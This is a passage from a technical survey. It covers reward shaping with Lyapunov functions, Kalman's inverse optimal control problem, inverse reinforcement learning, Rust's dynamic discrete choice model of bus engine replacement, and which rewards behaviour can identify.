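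The size of W now matters, which it would not in proper shaping. With W = 0.5x², which is also a control Lyapunov function, the learner with γ = 0 applies too little control and the state grows by a third per step. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that the best policy is stabilising for every discount factor if, from every state, some control lowers W by at least the cost of the step. In the example, this requires W to be at least 4.24x². If W does not meet this requirement, their general condition has the same form as before, but C is now a bound on the reshaped cost-to-go. C can be negative, so a smaller γ may be enough.

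With a small γ, the learner needs less data because it doesn't have to predict far ahead. Westenbroek and colleagues tested this with γ = 0 on two machines. The first was the A1, a four-legged robot whose existing controller followed speed commands poorly. They derived W from a crude linear model of the robot's body, and five minutes of walking data improved the tracking significantly. When they loaded the robot with a third of its own mass, one minute of data cut the tracking error to about a third.

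The second machine was a cart that had to swing a pole upright and balance it. Here W came from a value function trained in simulation with γ = 0.999. The policy from simulation failed on the real cart. After one ten-second trial with the reshaped cost, the learner could swing the pole up, and after a second trial it did so reliably and recovered from pushes.

They also compared the reshaped cost with a standard one in simulation, measuring how many steps of data each needed to reach a similar tracking error:

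| Task | With the W term | Standard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot following a speed | About 2,000 | About 24,000 |
| Four-legged robot carrying a load | About 22,000 | About 48,000 |
| Two-legged robot with doubled link masses | 40,000 | Not reached after 1.2 million |

These comparisons do not include a proper potential difference. In the runs with γ = 0, a potential difference would do nothing, so the whole benefit must come from the extra cost. But in the test with the load, both costs worked best with γ = 0.99, so much of the gain there may come from ordinary shaping. The method also depends on a reasonable W. When a pendulum's motor was too weak to lower W at every step, the learner needed a moderate discount factor.

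The theorem for the reshaped cost therefore matches the shaping theorem only when γ = 1. For smaller γ, the reshaped cost extends shaping for a different purpose, giving up the guarantee of an unchanged policy to gain stability.

### Queues and other unbounded systems

The shaping theorem assumes a bounded potential, but the number of jobs waiting in a queue has no upper limit, so a Lyapunov function that grows with it is unbounded. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, replace the discounted total with the average cost per step. They add W(s′) − W(s) to the cost, which is the correct form without discounting. A bounded potential would change no policy's average cost, but an unbounded W leaves the average unchanged only if its expected value grows more slowly than time. Pavse and colleagues prove that the best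 policies stay the same if the expected value of W remains bounded under them. They present this as the analogue of the 1999 theorem, so it is an acknowledged extension.

The experiments show why a learner might need the extra term even though it doesn't change the best policy. A server had to choose between two queues, and the only clear mistake was to serve an empty queue while jobs waited in the other. Random arrivals hid the effects of this mistake. A standard learning algorithm trained to minimise queue length continued to serve an empty queue about 40% of the time, and the queues grew. When the extra term used the squared queue lengths as W, the algorithm soon stopped making the mistake.

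For harder networks, Pavse and colleagues also compressed large queue lengths before feeding them to the neural network, and stability required both changes. In four of six networks, the combination beat or came close to MaxWeight, a scheduling rule that uses partial knowledge of the system's dynamics. Under the heaviest load, every method was unstable. In the queueing tests where W was the total queue length, they had to replace the original cost with a bounded one, so the theorem does not guarantee the best policy for the original cost in those runs.

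### Rotating the cost of a distribution

Shaping works unchanged for random transitions. Stability is harder to carry over because noise keeps pushing the state away from any fixed target. To address this, *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory* (Kordabad and Gros, 2022) extends dissipativity to discounted MDPs and defines stability for the probability distribution of the state.

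*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the distribution of states as the state of the problem. For example, how often a robot breaks a speed limit can be calculated from the distribution of its speeds, but not from their average. The policy chooses an action based on the current distribution, and the cost can measure how far that distribution is from a target. Individual states are random, but the current distribution and the action fully determine the next distribution. Shen and colleagues can therefore describe the distribution by a few parameters and apply the rotated cost of Diehl and of Angeli, whom they cite, without discounting. They keep the storage function at the final step, so the differences cancel as before, and under their conditions the rotated cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function for the distribution.

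The invariance step is again the same theorem, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge borrowing. The step is unnecessary when the cost measures the distance to the target distribution, because that cost is already positive everywhere except at the target, so the storage function can be zero. They checked their stability guarantees numerically on a simple linear system. They also trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, to match a target distribution of speeds. Feedback from the distribution improved the match, but they did not establish the guarantees for the learned policies.

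## Kalman's inverse problem of optimal control

Shaping and rotation change a cost without changing the best controller. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. He called this the inverse problem of optimal control.

Engineers could then compute the optimal control law for any quadratic cost, but they had no principled way to choose the cost. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, describe how designers tried one cost after another until the result looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement. They quote Kalman's hope that the inverse problem would reveal properties common to all optimal laws and distinguish them from laws that are not optimal in any sense.

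Without restrictions the problem is trivial, because a cost of zero makes every control law optimal. Kalman therefore assumed a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear control law, a quadratic cost, a single control input and a state that the controller can fully measure.

### The condition on feedback

In continuous time, the linear-quadratic problem has a state x that changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control. The cost is the integral over time of xᵀQx + u², where xᵀQx must never be negative. The weight on u² can be set to 1 because multiplying the whole cost by a positive number does not change which control minimizes it. The optimal control law has the form u = −Kx.

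Kalman proved that a stable law of this form is optimal for some Q if and only if, at every frequency ω,

|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1

The left-hand side measures what engineers call the return difference. Suppose we cut the wire that carries the control signal and feed in a wave of frequency ω. The return difference is the difference between this wave and the one the controller sends back, divided by the wave fed in. Engineers already knew that feedback divides the effect of small changes in the components by this amount. By Kalman's theorem, a stable law is therefore optimal exactly when its feedback never makes the system more sensitive to such changes.

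### One state variable

Let the state be a single number with dx/dt = ax + bu, let the law be u = −kx, and let the cost be the integral of qx² + u². Suppose the cost-to-go is px². Under the best control, the cost-to-go falls at exactly the rate at which the controller pays costs, so

0 = min over u of [ qx² + u² + 2px(ax + bu) ]

The minimum is at u = −bpx, so k = bp. Substituting this back gives

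q = k² − 2ak/b

Let a = b = 1. Without control the state grows, and with the control law it changes at the rate (1 − k)x, so any k above 1 stabilises the system. But not every stabilising gain is optimal for some q ≥ 0. The gain k = 3 implies q = 3, whereas k = 1.5 implies q = −0.75, which would reward the controller for being away from the target. Under that cost, letting x grow forever would be better still.

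Starting from x = 1, the integral of u² is 2.25 under both gains, but the integral of x² is 1 for k = 1.5 and 0.25 for k = 3. The weaker controller uses the same effort but accumulates four times the squared error, because it returns the state to zero more slowly. So k = 1.5 cannot be optimal for any cost that penalises error and effort in this way.

Kalman's condition leads to the same conclusion. At zero frequency the return difference has size k − 1, which is 0.5 for k = 1.5 and 2 for k = 3. Suppose an operator adds a constant command to the control to hold the system at some position. If the motor then becomes 1% stronger, the position shifts by about 2% with k = 1.5 and about 0.5% with k = 3.

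Gains between 1 and 2 are stable but not optimal. Someone who observes such a controller and assumes it maximises a reward of this form will infer a meaningless reward. The same gap gives optimal control laws a safety margin, since any gain above 2 can be halved without making the system unstable.

### Two state variables, many costs

A force v pushes a cart with position y₁ and velocity y₂. If the control law is v = −k₁y₁ − k₂y₂ and the cost is the integral of q₁y₁² + q₂y₂² + v², the same calculation gives q₁ = k₁² and q₂ = k₂² − 2k₁. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = √3, q₁ and q₂ are both 1.

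But the cost y₁² + cy₁y₂ + y₂² + v² leads to the same law for any number c. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) takes this example from work that Suga published in 1967. The term cy₁y₂ doesn't change the law because it is the rate of change of ½cy₁². By the time the cart comes to rest at the target, the term has contributed −½cy₁² evaluated at the starting position, which the controller cannot affect.

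This is a potential difference in continuous time. Suga's general result, as Yokoyama reports it, allows any smooth function of state and time whose rate of change does not depend directly on the control. Adding that rate of change to the cost leaves the optimal control law unchanged and shifts the optimal total by the function's starting value, up to an additive constant. For problems that stop at a fixed time, Suga required the function to have the same value at every final state, much as designers of shaped rewards set the final potential to zero. For linear systems without discounting, this is the shaping theorem restricted to certain potentials, and it appeared eight years before Porteus's work.

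Yokoyama objected that many of Suga's costs could be negative. In the cart example, the state's part of the cost can be negative unless c lies between −2 and 2. Yokoyama also proved that for a linear law on a controllable linear system (one that the controls can steer to any state), a polynomial state cost that is never negative must be quadratic. Requiring that the state cost never be negative therefore excludes many of Suga's alternatives, but it still allows an interval of values for c. The ambiguity disappears if there are as many independent controls as state variables and the control weights are known, which is why the one-variable example had a single answer.

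### What do pilots optimise?

Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the inverse problem to people. In the experiments they drew on, a person watched an error on a display and moved a control to keep it near zero, and researchers had fitted a linear formula to the person's responses. Obermayer and Muckler treated each formula as a control law and calculated the weights it implied. For the simplest formulas, they used the system dx/dt = −ax + u and obtained q = k(k + 2a), which is the result above with the sign of a reversed. This q is positive for every positive gain k, so the people these formulas described could always count as optimal.

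With two or three state variables, some weights were negative. In all eight models from one set of pilot data, the weight on the third variable was negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means the pilots wanted that variable to be large. Obermayer and Muckler suggested other explanations, for example that people minimise the absolute error instead of its square, or that the fitted formulas omitted feedback that people used.

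Their own numbers support the second explanation for these eight weights on the third variable. Each weight is, to within rounding, −2 times another coefficient listed for the same model. The same relation can arise with the cart, where a law that ignores velocity has k₂ = 0 and therefore q₂ = −2k₁. The eight negative signs thus came from the form of the fitted formula, whatever the pilot was trying to do. In a separate case, Obermayer and Muckler added moderate feedback from a missing variable and obtained an acceptable cost. They also warned that most conditions had only one subject and that vague instructions left subjects free to pursue different aims.

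### From a test to a design method

Yokoyama describes an early extension to nonlinear systems, also from 1967, in which Thau chose a candidate for the cost-to-go and worked out which state cost would make it correct. Where the resulting cost rate is positive, the candidate is also a Lyapunov function. In 1973, Moylan and Anderson found a counterpart of Kalman's condition for nonlinear systems. For a law u = −k(x) and a system that starts at its target, the integral of (u + k(x))² must be at least the integral of u² for every control signal u. Here u + k(x) is again the difference between the signal sent in and the signal returned.

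For linear systems with several controls, R is a matrix of control weights. If the cost-to-go is xᵀPx, a known gain K is optimal when

BᵀP = RK and AᵀP + PA + Q = KᵀRK

The equations are linear in the unknowns P, Q and R, unlike in the ordinary problem of finding K. Together with the sign conditions on the matrices, they form linear matrix inequalities, which a computer can solve efficiently. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) credits this formulation to a 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues. If the inequalities have no solution, the law is not optimal for any quadratic cost. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) imposes these inequalities while fitting a law to an expert's demonstrations, so that the fitted law must be optimal for some quadratic cost.

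Freeman and Kokotović used the inverse problem for design in 1996. They showed that control Lyapunov functions, extended to allow for disturbances, are value functions for some sensible cost. A designer can therefore find a stabilising law and then construct the cost, without solving the Bellman equation. In the one-variable example with a = b = 1, px² is a control Lyapunov function for every positive p, and it is the cost-to-go for some q ≥ 0 provided the weight on u² is at most p/2.

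### Human movement and robots

Real observers rarely know the control law. They have noisy recordings of movements, often of nonlinear systems. Rawat and Rust trace how researchers adapted Kalman's problem to this setting, beginning with Mombaur and colleagues' 2010 study of human walking and Berret and colleagues' 2011 study of arm movements. Both groups chose a candidate cost function, solved the whole control problem for it, compared the solution with the recorded movement and adjusted the cost function. Repeating the full solution takes too much computation for complicated bodies. Levine and Koltun avoided it in 2012 by using a probabilistic approximation around each demonstration. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method that used neural networks, merged this line of work with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

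The terms "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) now overlap. Robotics slides from the University of Washington (2020) use "inverse optimal control" for a method that their reading list calls IRL. In one example, a robot arm learns from demonstrations to hold a cup upright and keep it away from the space above electronic devices. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by contrast, Arora and Doshi describe the aim of inverse optimal control as learning the policy, which Kalman took as given.

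### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed Kalman's question for MDPs. Their simplest case has finitely many states, known transition probabilities, a known policy and a reward that depends only on the state. Label the policy's action in each state as action 1, and let P₁ and Pₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action 1 and another action a. The values under the policy are (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

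(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for all actions, so the inequality compares only the values of the states that the actions lead to.

If the foreman always runs the machine gently, the inequality requires a working machine to be worth at least as much as a broken one, which reduces to R(working) ≥ R(broken). Any pair of rewards that meets this condition fits his behaviour, including zero for both. To choose one pair, Ng and Russell maximise the margin by which the observed action beats the next-best action, summed over states. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lists two further parts of the program, a limit on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours rewards of zero. With a limit of 10 and a small penalty, the program returns 10 for a working machine and −10 for a broken one. At γ = 0.9, gentle running then beats hard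 running by 9, although the true margin was 0.5.

The two methods share a first step. Fixing the policy makes the conditions for optimality linear in the unknown reward, which leads to a linear program for finite MDPs and to matrix inequalities for quadratic costs. But neither theorem contains the other, because the assumptions differ:

| | Kalman | Ng and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| System | Linear, without randomness | MDP with finitely or infinitely many states |
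| Behaviour given | A linear control law | A whole policy, or sampled trajectories |
| Unknown | Quadratic state cost | Reward for each state, or weights on chosen features |
| Answer | Conditions that fitting costs must meet | One reward, chosen for its margin |

Kalman and Ng and Russell also differ in how they treat behaviour that fits badly. Kalman can reject a control law because he requires control to have a positive cost, which rules out the trivial cost of zero. A reward of zero always satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, so their method will explain any policy. At γ = 0.5 the foreman was right to run the machine hard, because doing so earned more each day. A reward that depends only on the state cannot express this, and the inequalities then require a broken machine to be worth at least as much as a working one. The misfit appears as an odd preference, much as it did for the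 pilots.

Ng and Russell describe the reward as a weighted sum of features when the state space is large, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also do so when they have only sampled trajectories. There may then be no useful reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. According to Parr, they replace the strict inequalities with a penalty for violating them, so the program returns the reward that fits best. Control theorists later did something similar. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) first tests whether any quadratic cost fits a control law over a finite period. If none does, it computes the cost whose optimal controls are closest to the observed ones. Because the test is separate, the user knows whether the inferred cost explains the behaviour or only approximates it.

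## Inferring rewards from behaviour: one model in two fields

Kalman, and later Ng and Russell, started from behaviour that is exactly optimal for some reward. But in real records, the same person often makes different choices in what looks like the same situation. In the 1980s econometricians explained this by assuming that people choose optimally, but for reasons the records only partly show. Machine-learning researchers later reached the same equations from a principle for drawing cautious conclusions from limited data.

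### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. He gave the economist John Rust the records of 162 buses from 1974 to 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models Zurcher as making one decision per bus each month. He can keep the engine and pay operating costs that rise with its mileage, or install a rebuilt one for several thousand dollars and start again from zero miles. Rust wanted to infer these costs, as Zurcher perceived them, from Zurcher's decisions. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which starts from the costs and derives the best replacement rule. Ng and Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in much the same way 13 years later.

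If only mileage mattered, the best rule would be to replace every engine once it passed a certain mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Researchers usually accounted for such variation by adding a random error to the predicted decision. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the model first assumes that Zurcher optimises and then lets him depart from the optimum at random. In Rust's own model, Zurcher knows things that the records leave out. For example, a driver may have reported that the bus was running smoothly, or the service bays may all be full. The best rule takes these circumstances into account and allows for the new ones that will arise next month.

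Rust estimated the model on 104 of the buses, with mileage divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. For the 67 newest buses, an engine replacement cost 11.7 in the model's units. Zurcher's accounts recorded the actual cost as $9,499, so one unit was worth about $810. The monthly operating cost therefore rose by about $3.90 for every 5,000 miles. (The article's text gives $3.75, which does not quite match its table.) For the 37 older buses, it rose by only $1.70. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced engines about 57,600 miles earlier on the newer buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

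The model fitted the pooled data significantly better than a version in which Zurcher considered only the current month. When Rust asked Zurcher which curve best described his chances of replacing an engine, he picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, which came from the preferred cost functions. But one test gave strong evidence that, for the newer buses, the hidden circumstances persisted from month to month, which the model rules out.

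As with the Danish car tax, past data alone showed little about demand because engine prices had barely changed. Once Rust had estimated the costs, he could compute how many engines Zurcher would replace at any price.

### Hidden reasons as Gumbel shocks

Rust's model is a dynamic discrete choice (DDC) model. It represents the hidden reasons by adding a shock ε(a) to the reward r(s, a) of each action. Rust assumed that, once the current state is known, past shocks carry no information about new ones. He drew the shocks from a Gumbel distribution, which is convenient because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is itself a Gumbel variable.

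Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action without today's shock. The decision maker takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Averaging over the shocks gives three equations:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The sums in the first two equations run over the available actions b. The first equation is the logit formula, which the economist Daniel McFadden had already used for one-off choices. The other two form what machine-learning researchers call the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This value is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The decision maker gains the excess by responding to circumstances.

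In the workshop with γ = 0.9, the foreman runs a working machine gently on 66% of days, and these equations give the machine a value of 64.1 instead of 60. The shock to gentle running averages 0.41 on the days he chooses it. The shock to hard running averages 1.09 on the other days, because he needs a larger shock to choose the action with the lower value. In general, the shock to the chosen action averages −log π(a|s), so rarer choices imply larger hidden shocks on average.

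### The least committed policy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from features of behaviour, such as the number of repairs or the distance travelled, rather than from shocks. They totalled each feature over the records. If the unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, every policy with the same expected totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. An observer can therefore do as well as the recorded person by finding a policy that matches that person's totals.

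Usually many policies match the recorded averages. Suppose a machine has three speeds, which cause 0, 1 and 2 units of wear, and its recorded wear averages 1. Always using the middle speed matches this average, as does switching evenly between slow and fast, or using each speed a third of the time. Of the matching policies, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which here is the even three-way split. They follow the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 for choosing the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the known facts.

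If the average wear were 0.5, the highest-entropy policy would use the three speeds about 62%, 27% and 12% of the time. These probabilities are proportional to exp(−0.83 × wear). The coefficient −0.83 is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint on wear shifts the policy away from an even split. It is also the inferred reward per unit of wear.

The same holds over time. Let F be the vector of feature totals and θ the vector of multipliers, one for each feature. The observer looks for the policy that maximises

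entropy of the policy + θ · (expected F − observed F)

Because the observed totals are fixed, for a given θ this amounts to maximising the expected sum of θ · f(s, a) − log π(a|s) over all steps, where f(s, a) lists the features of one step. This is a Markov decision process with reward θ · f(s, a) and an entropy bonus. The derivation does not assume that the observed person maximises anything.

The word "causal" in the title matters when outcomes are random. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty about each action given what has happened so far. Ziebart and colleagues compared it with an approach that treats later states as known in advance. Under that approach, the foreman would judge running the machine hard almost as if it never broke, minus a fixed penalty of log 2, or 0.69. In simulated games of pursuit and evasion, the causal model consistently predicted the players' next actions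 better.

### Why the equations are the same

The remaining step is to solve the problem with the entropy bonus included. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a full, state-by-state proof that the solution satisfies the three DDC equations.

Suppose the values Q(s, a) of the actions in state s are known, each including the best possible future. The policy must choose probabilities p(a) to maximise

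Σ p(a) Q(s, a) − Σ p(a) log p(a)

At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log p(a) − 1 must be the same for every action. So p(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the logit formula, and log p(a) = Q(s, a) − log Σ exp Q(s, b). Substituting this into the expression above leaves log Σ exp Q(s, b), which is the DDC formula for V(s). The third equation follows because Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

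The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, by the same argument as for the ordinary one. If the two models have the same reward and discount factor, they therefore have the same values and policy, and they predict the same records.

In the workshop example, the two quantities that the proof matches are both 0.64. The first is the entropy of the foreman's 66–34 split. The second is the average shock to the action he chooses in the DDC model, 0.66 × 0.41 + 0.34 × 1.09. The machine-learning model's daily bonus for randomness therefore equals the foreman's average daily gain from his hidden reasons in the economists' model.

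The equations agree term by term only if the shocks have a mean of zero and a scale of 1, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. Rust had already normalised the shocks in this way. Kang shows that using standard Gumbel shocks, which have a mean of 0.577, would raise every Q by the same constant, about 5.2 when γ = 0.9, and leave the policy unchanged. If the shocks have scale σ, the entropy weight must also be σ. σ cannot be estimated from behaviour, because doubling both σ and all the rewards does not change any choice, so Rust needed Zurcher's accounts to convert the estimates into dollars.

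The original papers also differ in their treatment of time. Ziebart and colleagues sum undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, whereas Rust discounts rewards over an infinite horizon. Kang's proof uses the discounted version of both models, but its state-by-state argument holds for either treatment of time.

The two fields also fit the model in nearly the same way. Econometricians choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, for rewards linear in the features, the gradient of this likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the predicted totals. Maximising the likelihood therefore makes the two sets of totals equal. With discounting, they match exactly only if the likelihood discounts later choices at the same rate. Rust's likelihood counts every month equally, so in a small sample his estimate could differ slightly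 from the one that matches the features.

According to Rawat and Rust, the machine-learning researchers Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues independently rediscovered the economists' derivation of the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks in 2024.

### What to do with the randomness

The records fit both explanations, but it matters to anyone who uses the inferred reward whether Zurcher had hidden reasons or simply varied his choices. Suppose an engineer wants a machine to take over Zurcher's job. If his variation was noise, the machine should drop it and always take the highest-value action. If he was responding to full service bays and drivers' reports, a machine that has only the odometer reading will do worse than he did.

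Ziebart and colleagues tested a case in which the variation was noise. They took a controller that could hover a simulated helicopter, disturbed its actions at random and recorded five flights of 100 steps. They then inferred a cost function from these flights and computed the best controller for it. Measured by the true cost function, this controller did better than the recorded flights. They also tried an older method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations score higher than all alternatives by a margin. The best controller for the reward it inferred performed poorly.

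Another test used data from a simulation closer to the economists' model. A simulated mechanic tested and replaced car parts, each time picking the action with the highest sum of long-run value and a random shock. The entropy model predicted the mechanic's choices better than a model that copied past frequencies, even with about a tenth of the training data. The shocks were Gaussian, so the logit formula can be useful even when shocks do not follow a Gumbel distribution.

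Economists have also asked why anyone would value entropy for its own sake. Rawat and Rust point to a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay in which people gather information about their options and the entropy term represents the cost of that information. The model produces logit probabilities for a single choice, but a version for repeated choices would also have to track what the person has already learned.

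### Bayesian IRL is a different model

Two models can share a softmax formula and still differ. Ramachandran and Amir brought the formula into IRL in 2007 with Bayesian IRL. Their method starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function, updates it on the recorded choices and draws samples from the resulting distribution. They also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards of zero.

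Rawat and Rust explain that Bayesian IRL applies the softmax to values from the ordinary Bellman equation. The model treats today's choice as random but computes these values as if the decision maker will always choose the best action from tomorrow on, so they leave out future shocks or entropy bonuses.

In the workshop, the ordinary values of gentle and hard running are 60 and 59.5, so Bayesian IRL predicts gentle running on 62% of days. The DDC model predicts 66% because it also includes the value of having a choice tomorrow, which the foreman loses if the machine breaks and can only be repaired. If someone saw gentle running on 66% of days and knew every reward except the one for hard running, they would infer a reward of 9.8 with Bayesian IRL instead of the true 10.

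The error is small here, but it would grow if an action closed off many later options. The two models agree when the future is given no weight, or when future shocks are worth the same in every state. Bayesian IRL treated random choices as mistakes made after optimising, an approach Rust had rejected twenty years earlier.

### What each estimator must compute

The two fields developed different algorithms, even though they used the same model and nearly the same criterion. All the algorithms in the table require transition probabilities and few enough states to go through one by one.

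| Method | Before the search | During the search |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point (Rust) | Estimate transitions | Solve the soft Bellman equation for every trial reward |
| Two-step CCP (Hotz and Miller, 1993) | Estimate transitions and choice probabilities; value each feature | Evaluate the logit formula |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002) | As for two-step CCP | Fit the reward, update the choice probabilities and values, and repeat |
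| Maximum causal entropy (Ziebart and colleagues) | Obtain transitions | Make a backward and a forward pass for every trial reward |

The nested fixed point method has an outer loop that tries out rewards and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each one. Rust used Newton's method for the inner loop. On an IBM personal computer, it solved for 90 unknowns in two iterations, which took about a minute. One evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes. The work in each Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so a problem with ten times as many states could take a thousand times as long.

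Hotz and Miller used the decision maker's own choices to avoid the inner loop, so the observer doesn't have to find the best policy. In the workshop, suppose the observer knows every reward except h, the reward for hard running. The foreman ran the machine gently on 66% of recorded days, and this frequency also gives the average shock to each chosen action. A pair of linear equations then gives the value of continuing to behave this way, which is 34.9 + 2.91h for a working machine. With this value, the model's log-odds of gentle running are 9.373 − 0.869h. The recorded log-odds are 0.684, so h is 10.

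When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same method solves one linear system for each feature and one more for the shocks. But errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the rewards. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore used the fitted reward to improve the probabilities and repeated the procedure. If the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as the nested fixed point method applied to the same likelihood. Rawat and Rust rank the repeated procedure as faster than the nested fixed point method and slower than the two-step estimator.

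The backward pass of Ziebart and colleagues applies the soft Bellman equation from the last step to the first, so it serves the same purpose as Rust's inner loop. Their forward pass then follows the resulting policy from the starting states and adds up the features it is expected to produce. Subtracting these totals from the observed ones gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Rust obtained the corresponding derivatives as a by-product of Newton's method.

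An endless future has no last step, so IRL programs typically repeat the backward pass until the values settle. At Rust's discount factor of 0.9999, each pass is guaranteed to remove only a ten-thousandth of the remaining error. The choice of inner solver can also distort comparisons between methods. Su and Judd reported in 2012 that a rival method was much faster than the nested fixed point, but they had used repeated passes for the nested fixed point's inner loop. Rawat and Rust recount that the two methods took about the same time when the inner loop used Newton's method.

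### Methods that draw on both fields

Recent estimators combine the economists' shortcuts with machine-learning methods for large state spaces. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) kept the two steps of Hotz and Miller but learned the value of each feature from the recorded moves between states, using temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Their method therefore needs no model of the transition probabilities, and it includes a further step to correct for errors in the learned values. The older methods remain more precise if the analyst can write down the right transition model with few parameters.

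Kang objects that one version of this method can diverge. In a two-state counterexample, every true value is zero, but the estimates grow without limit because 99% of the data come from the state that the system leaves immediately. Kang assumes that the method estimates the value of always taking one reference action, using data from all the decision maker's choices. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the method instead estimates the value of the observed policy. Kang's stability argument covers that case if the data contain each state in its long-run proportion.

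In 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain proposed an alternative called GLADIUS, which fits values with neural networks. Fitting them by the obvious method would penalise unpredictable outcomes. That method minimises the squared gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, using the recorded next state in place of the average over next states. After a day of hard running, the next state is worth either 64.1 or 53.7, so even the correct values leave an average squared gap of 22. Minimising the gap would therefore distort the values to make the outcomes look more alike.

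GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, so it can estimate and subtract this unwanted part. The inferred reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted prediction. Like most DDC estimators, it needs to know the reward for one action in each state in advance. Rawat and Rust report that its error shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps and of observations, the first such guarantee for this kind of method. The guarantee assumes that the two networks can represent the true functions.

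Oğuz and Bray (2026) returned to the nested fixed point method and removed its inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. They report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, but as the Su and Judd case showed, the size of a speed-up depends on how well the slower method was programmed. Their estimators also allow the reward to be a neural network.

Estimators that learn directly from recorded transitions still assume that the decision maker expected outcomes to occur as often as they do in the data. To predict what Zurcher would do with engines that wear out differently, an analyst would need a model of the new transitions as well as his costs.

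## Which rewards behaviour can identify

Rust used two assumptions to infer Harold Zurcher's costs from his choices. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that running a bus with no miles on its engine costs nothing. Without such assumptions, many different costs would fit Zurcher's choices equally well, even with unlimited records. Econometricians would say that the choices alone do not identify the costs.

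### What choice probabilities determine

In the model that DDC and entropy-based IRL share, π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). The log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is therefore the difference between their values:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

This is the Hotz–Miller inversion, from the 1993 paper behind the two-step estimator. Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities also determine these differences for other known shock distributions, though the formula changes.

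The workshop foreman, at γ = 0.9, runs a working machine gently on 66% of days and hard on 34%. The log of the ratio of these frequencies is 0.68, so gentle running is worth 0.68 more to him. An observer can't infer the level of the values from his choices, because he would choose the same way if both actions were worth 100 more. The observer also can't tell how the 0.68 arises, which is that hard running earns 4 more today but lowers expected future value by 4.68.

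The workshop has three unknown rewards, for gentle running, hard running and repair, but the records give only one number, the 66%, so two rewards remain free. In general, n states with k actions each have nk rewards. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, the records give only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards free, one per state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this count to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

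### One free potential per state

The softmax formula also implies that log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q gives

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. The left-hand side is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = V₁ − V₂

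The two rewards therefore differ by potential-based shaping. Conversely, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it does not change a softmax policy. So the rewards that fit a given policy are exactly the shaped versions of any one of them. A potential has one free number per state, which matches the earlier count.

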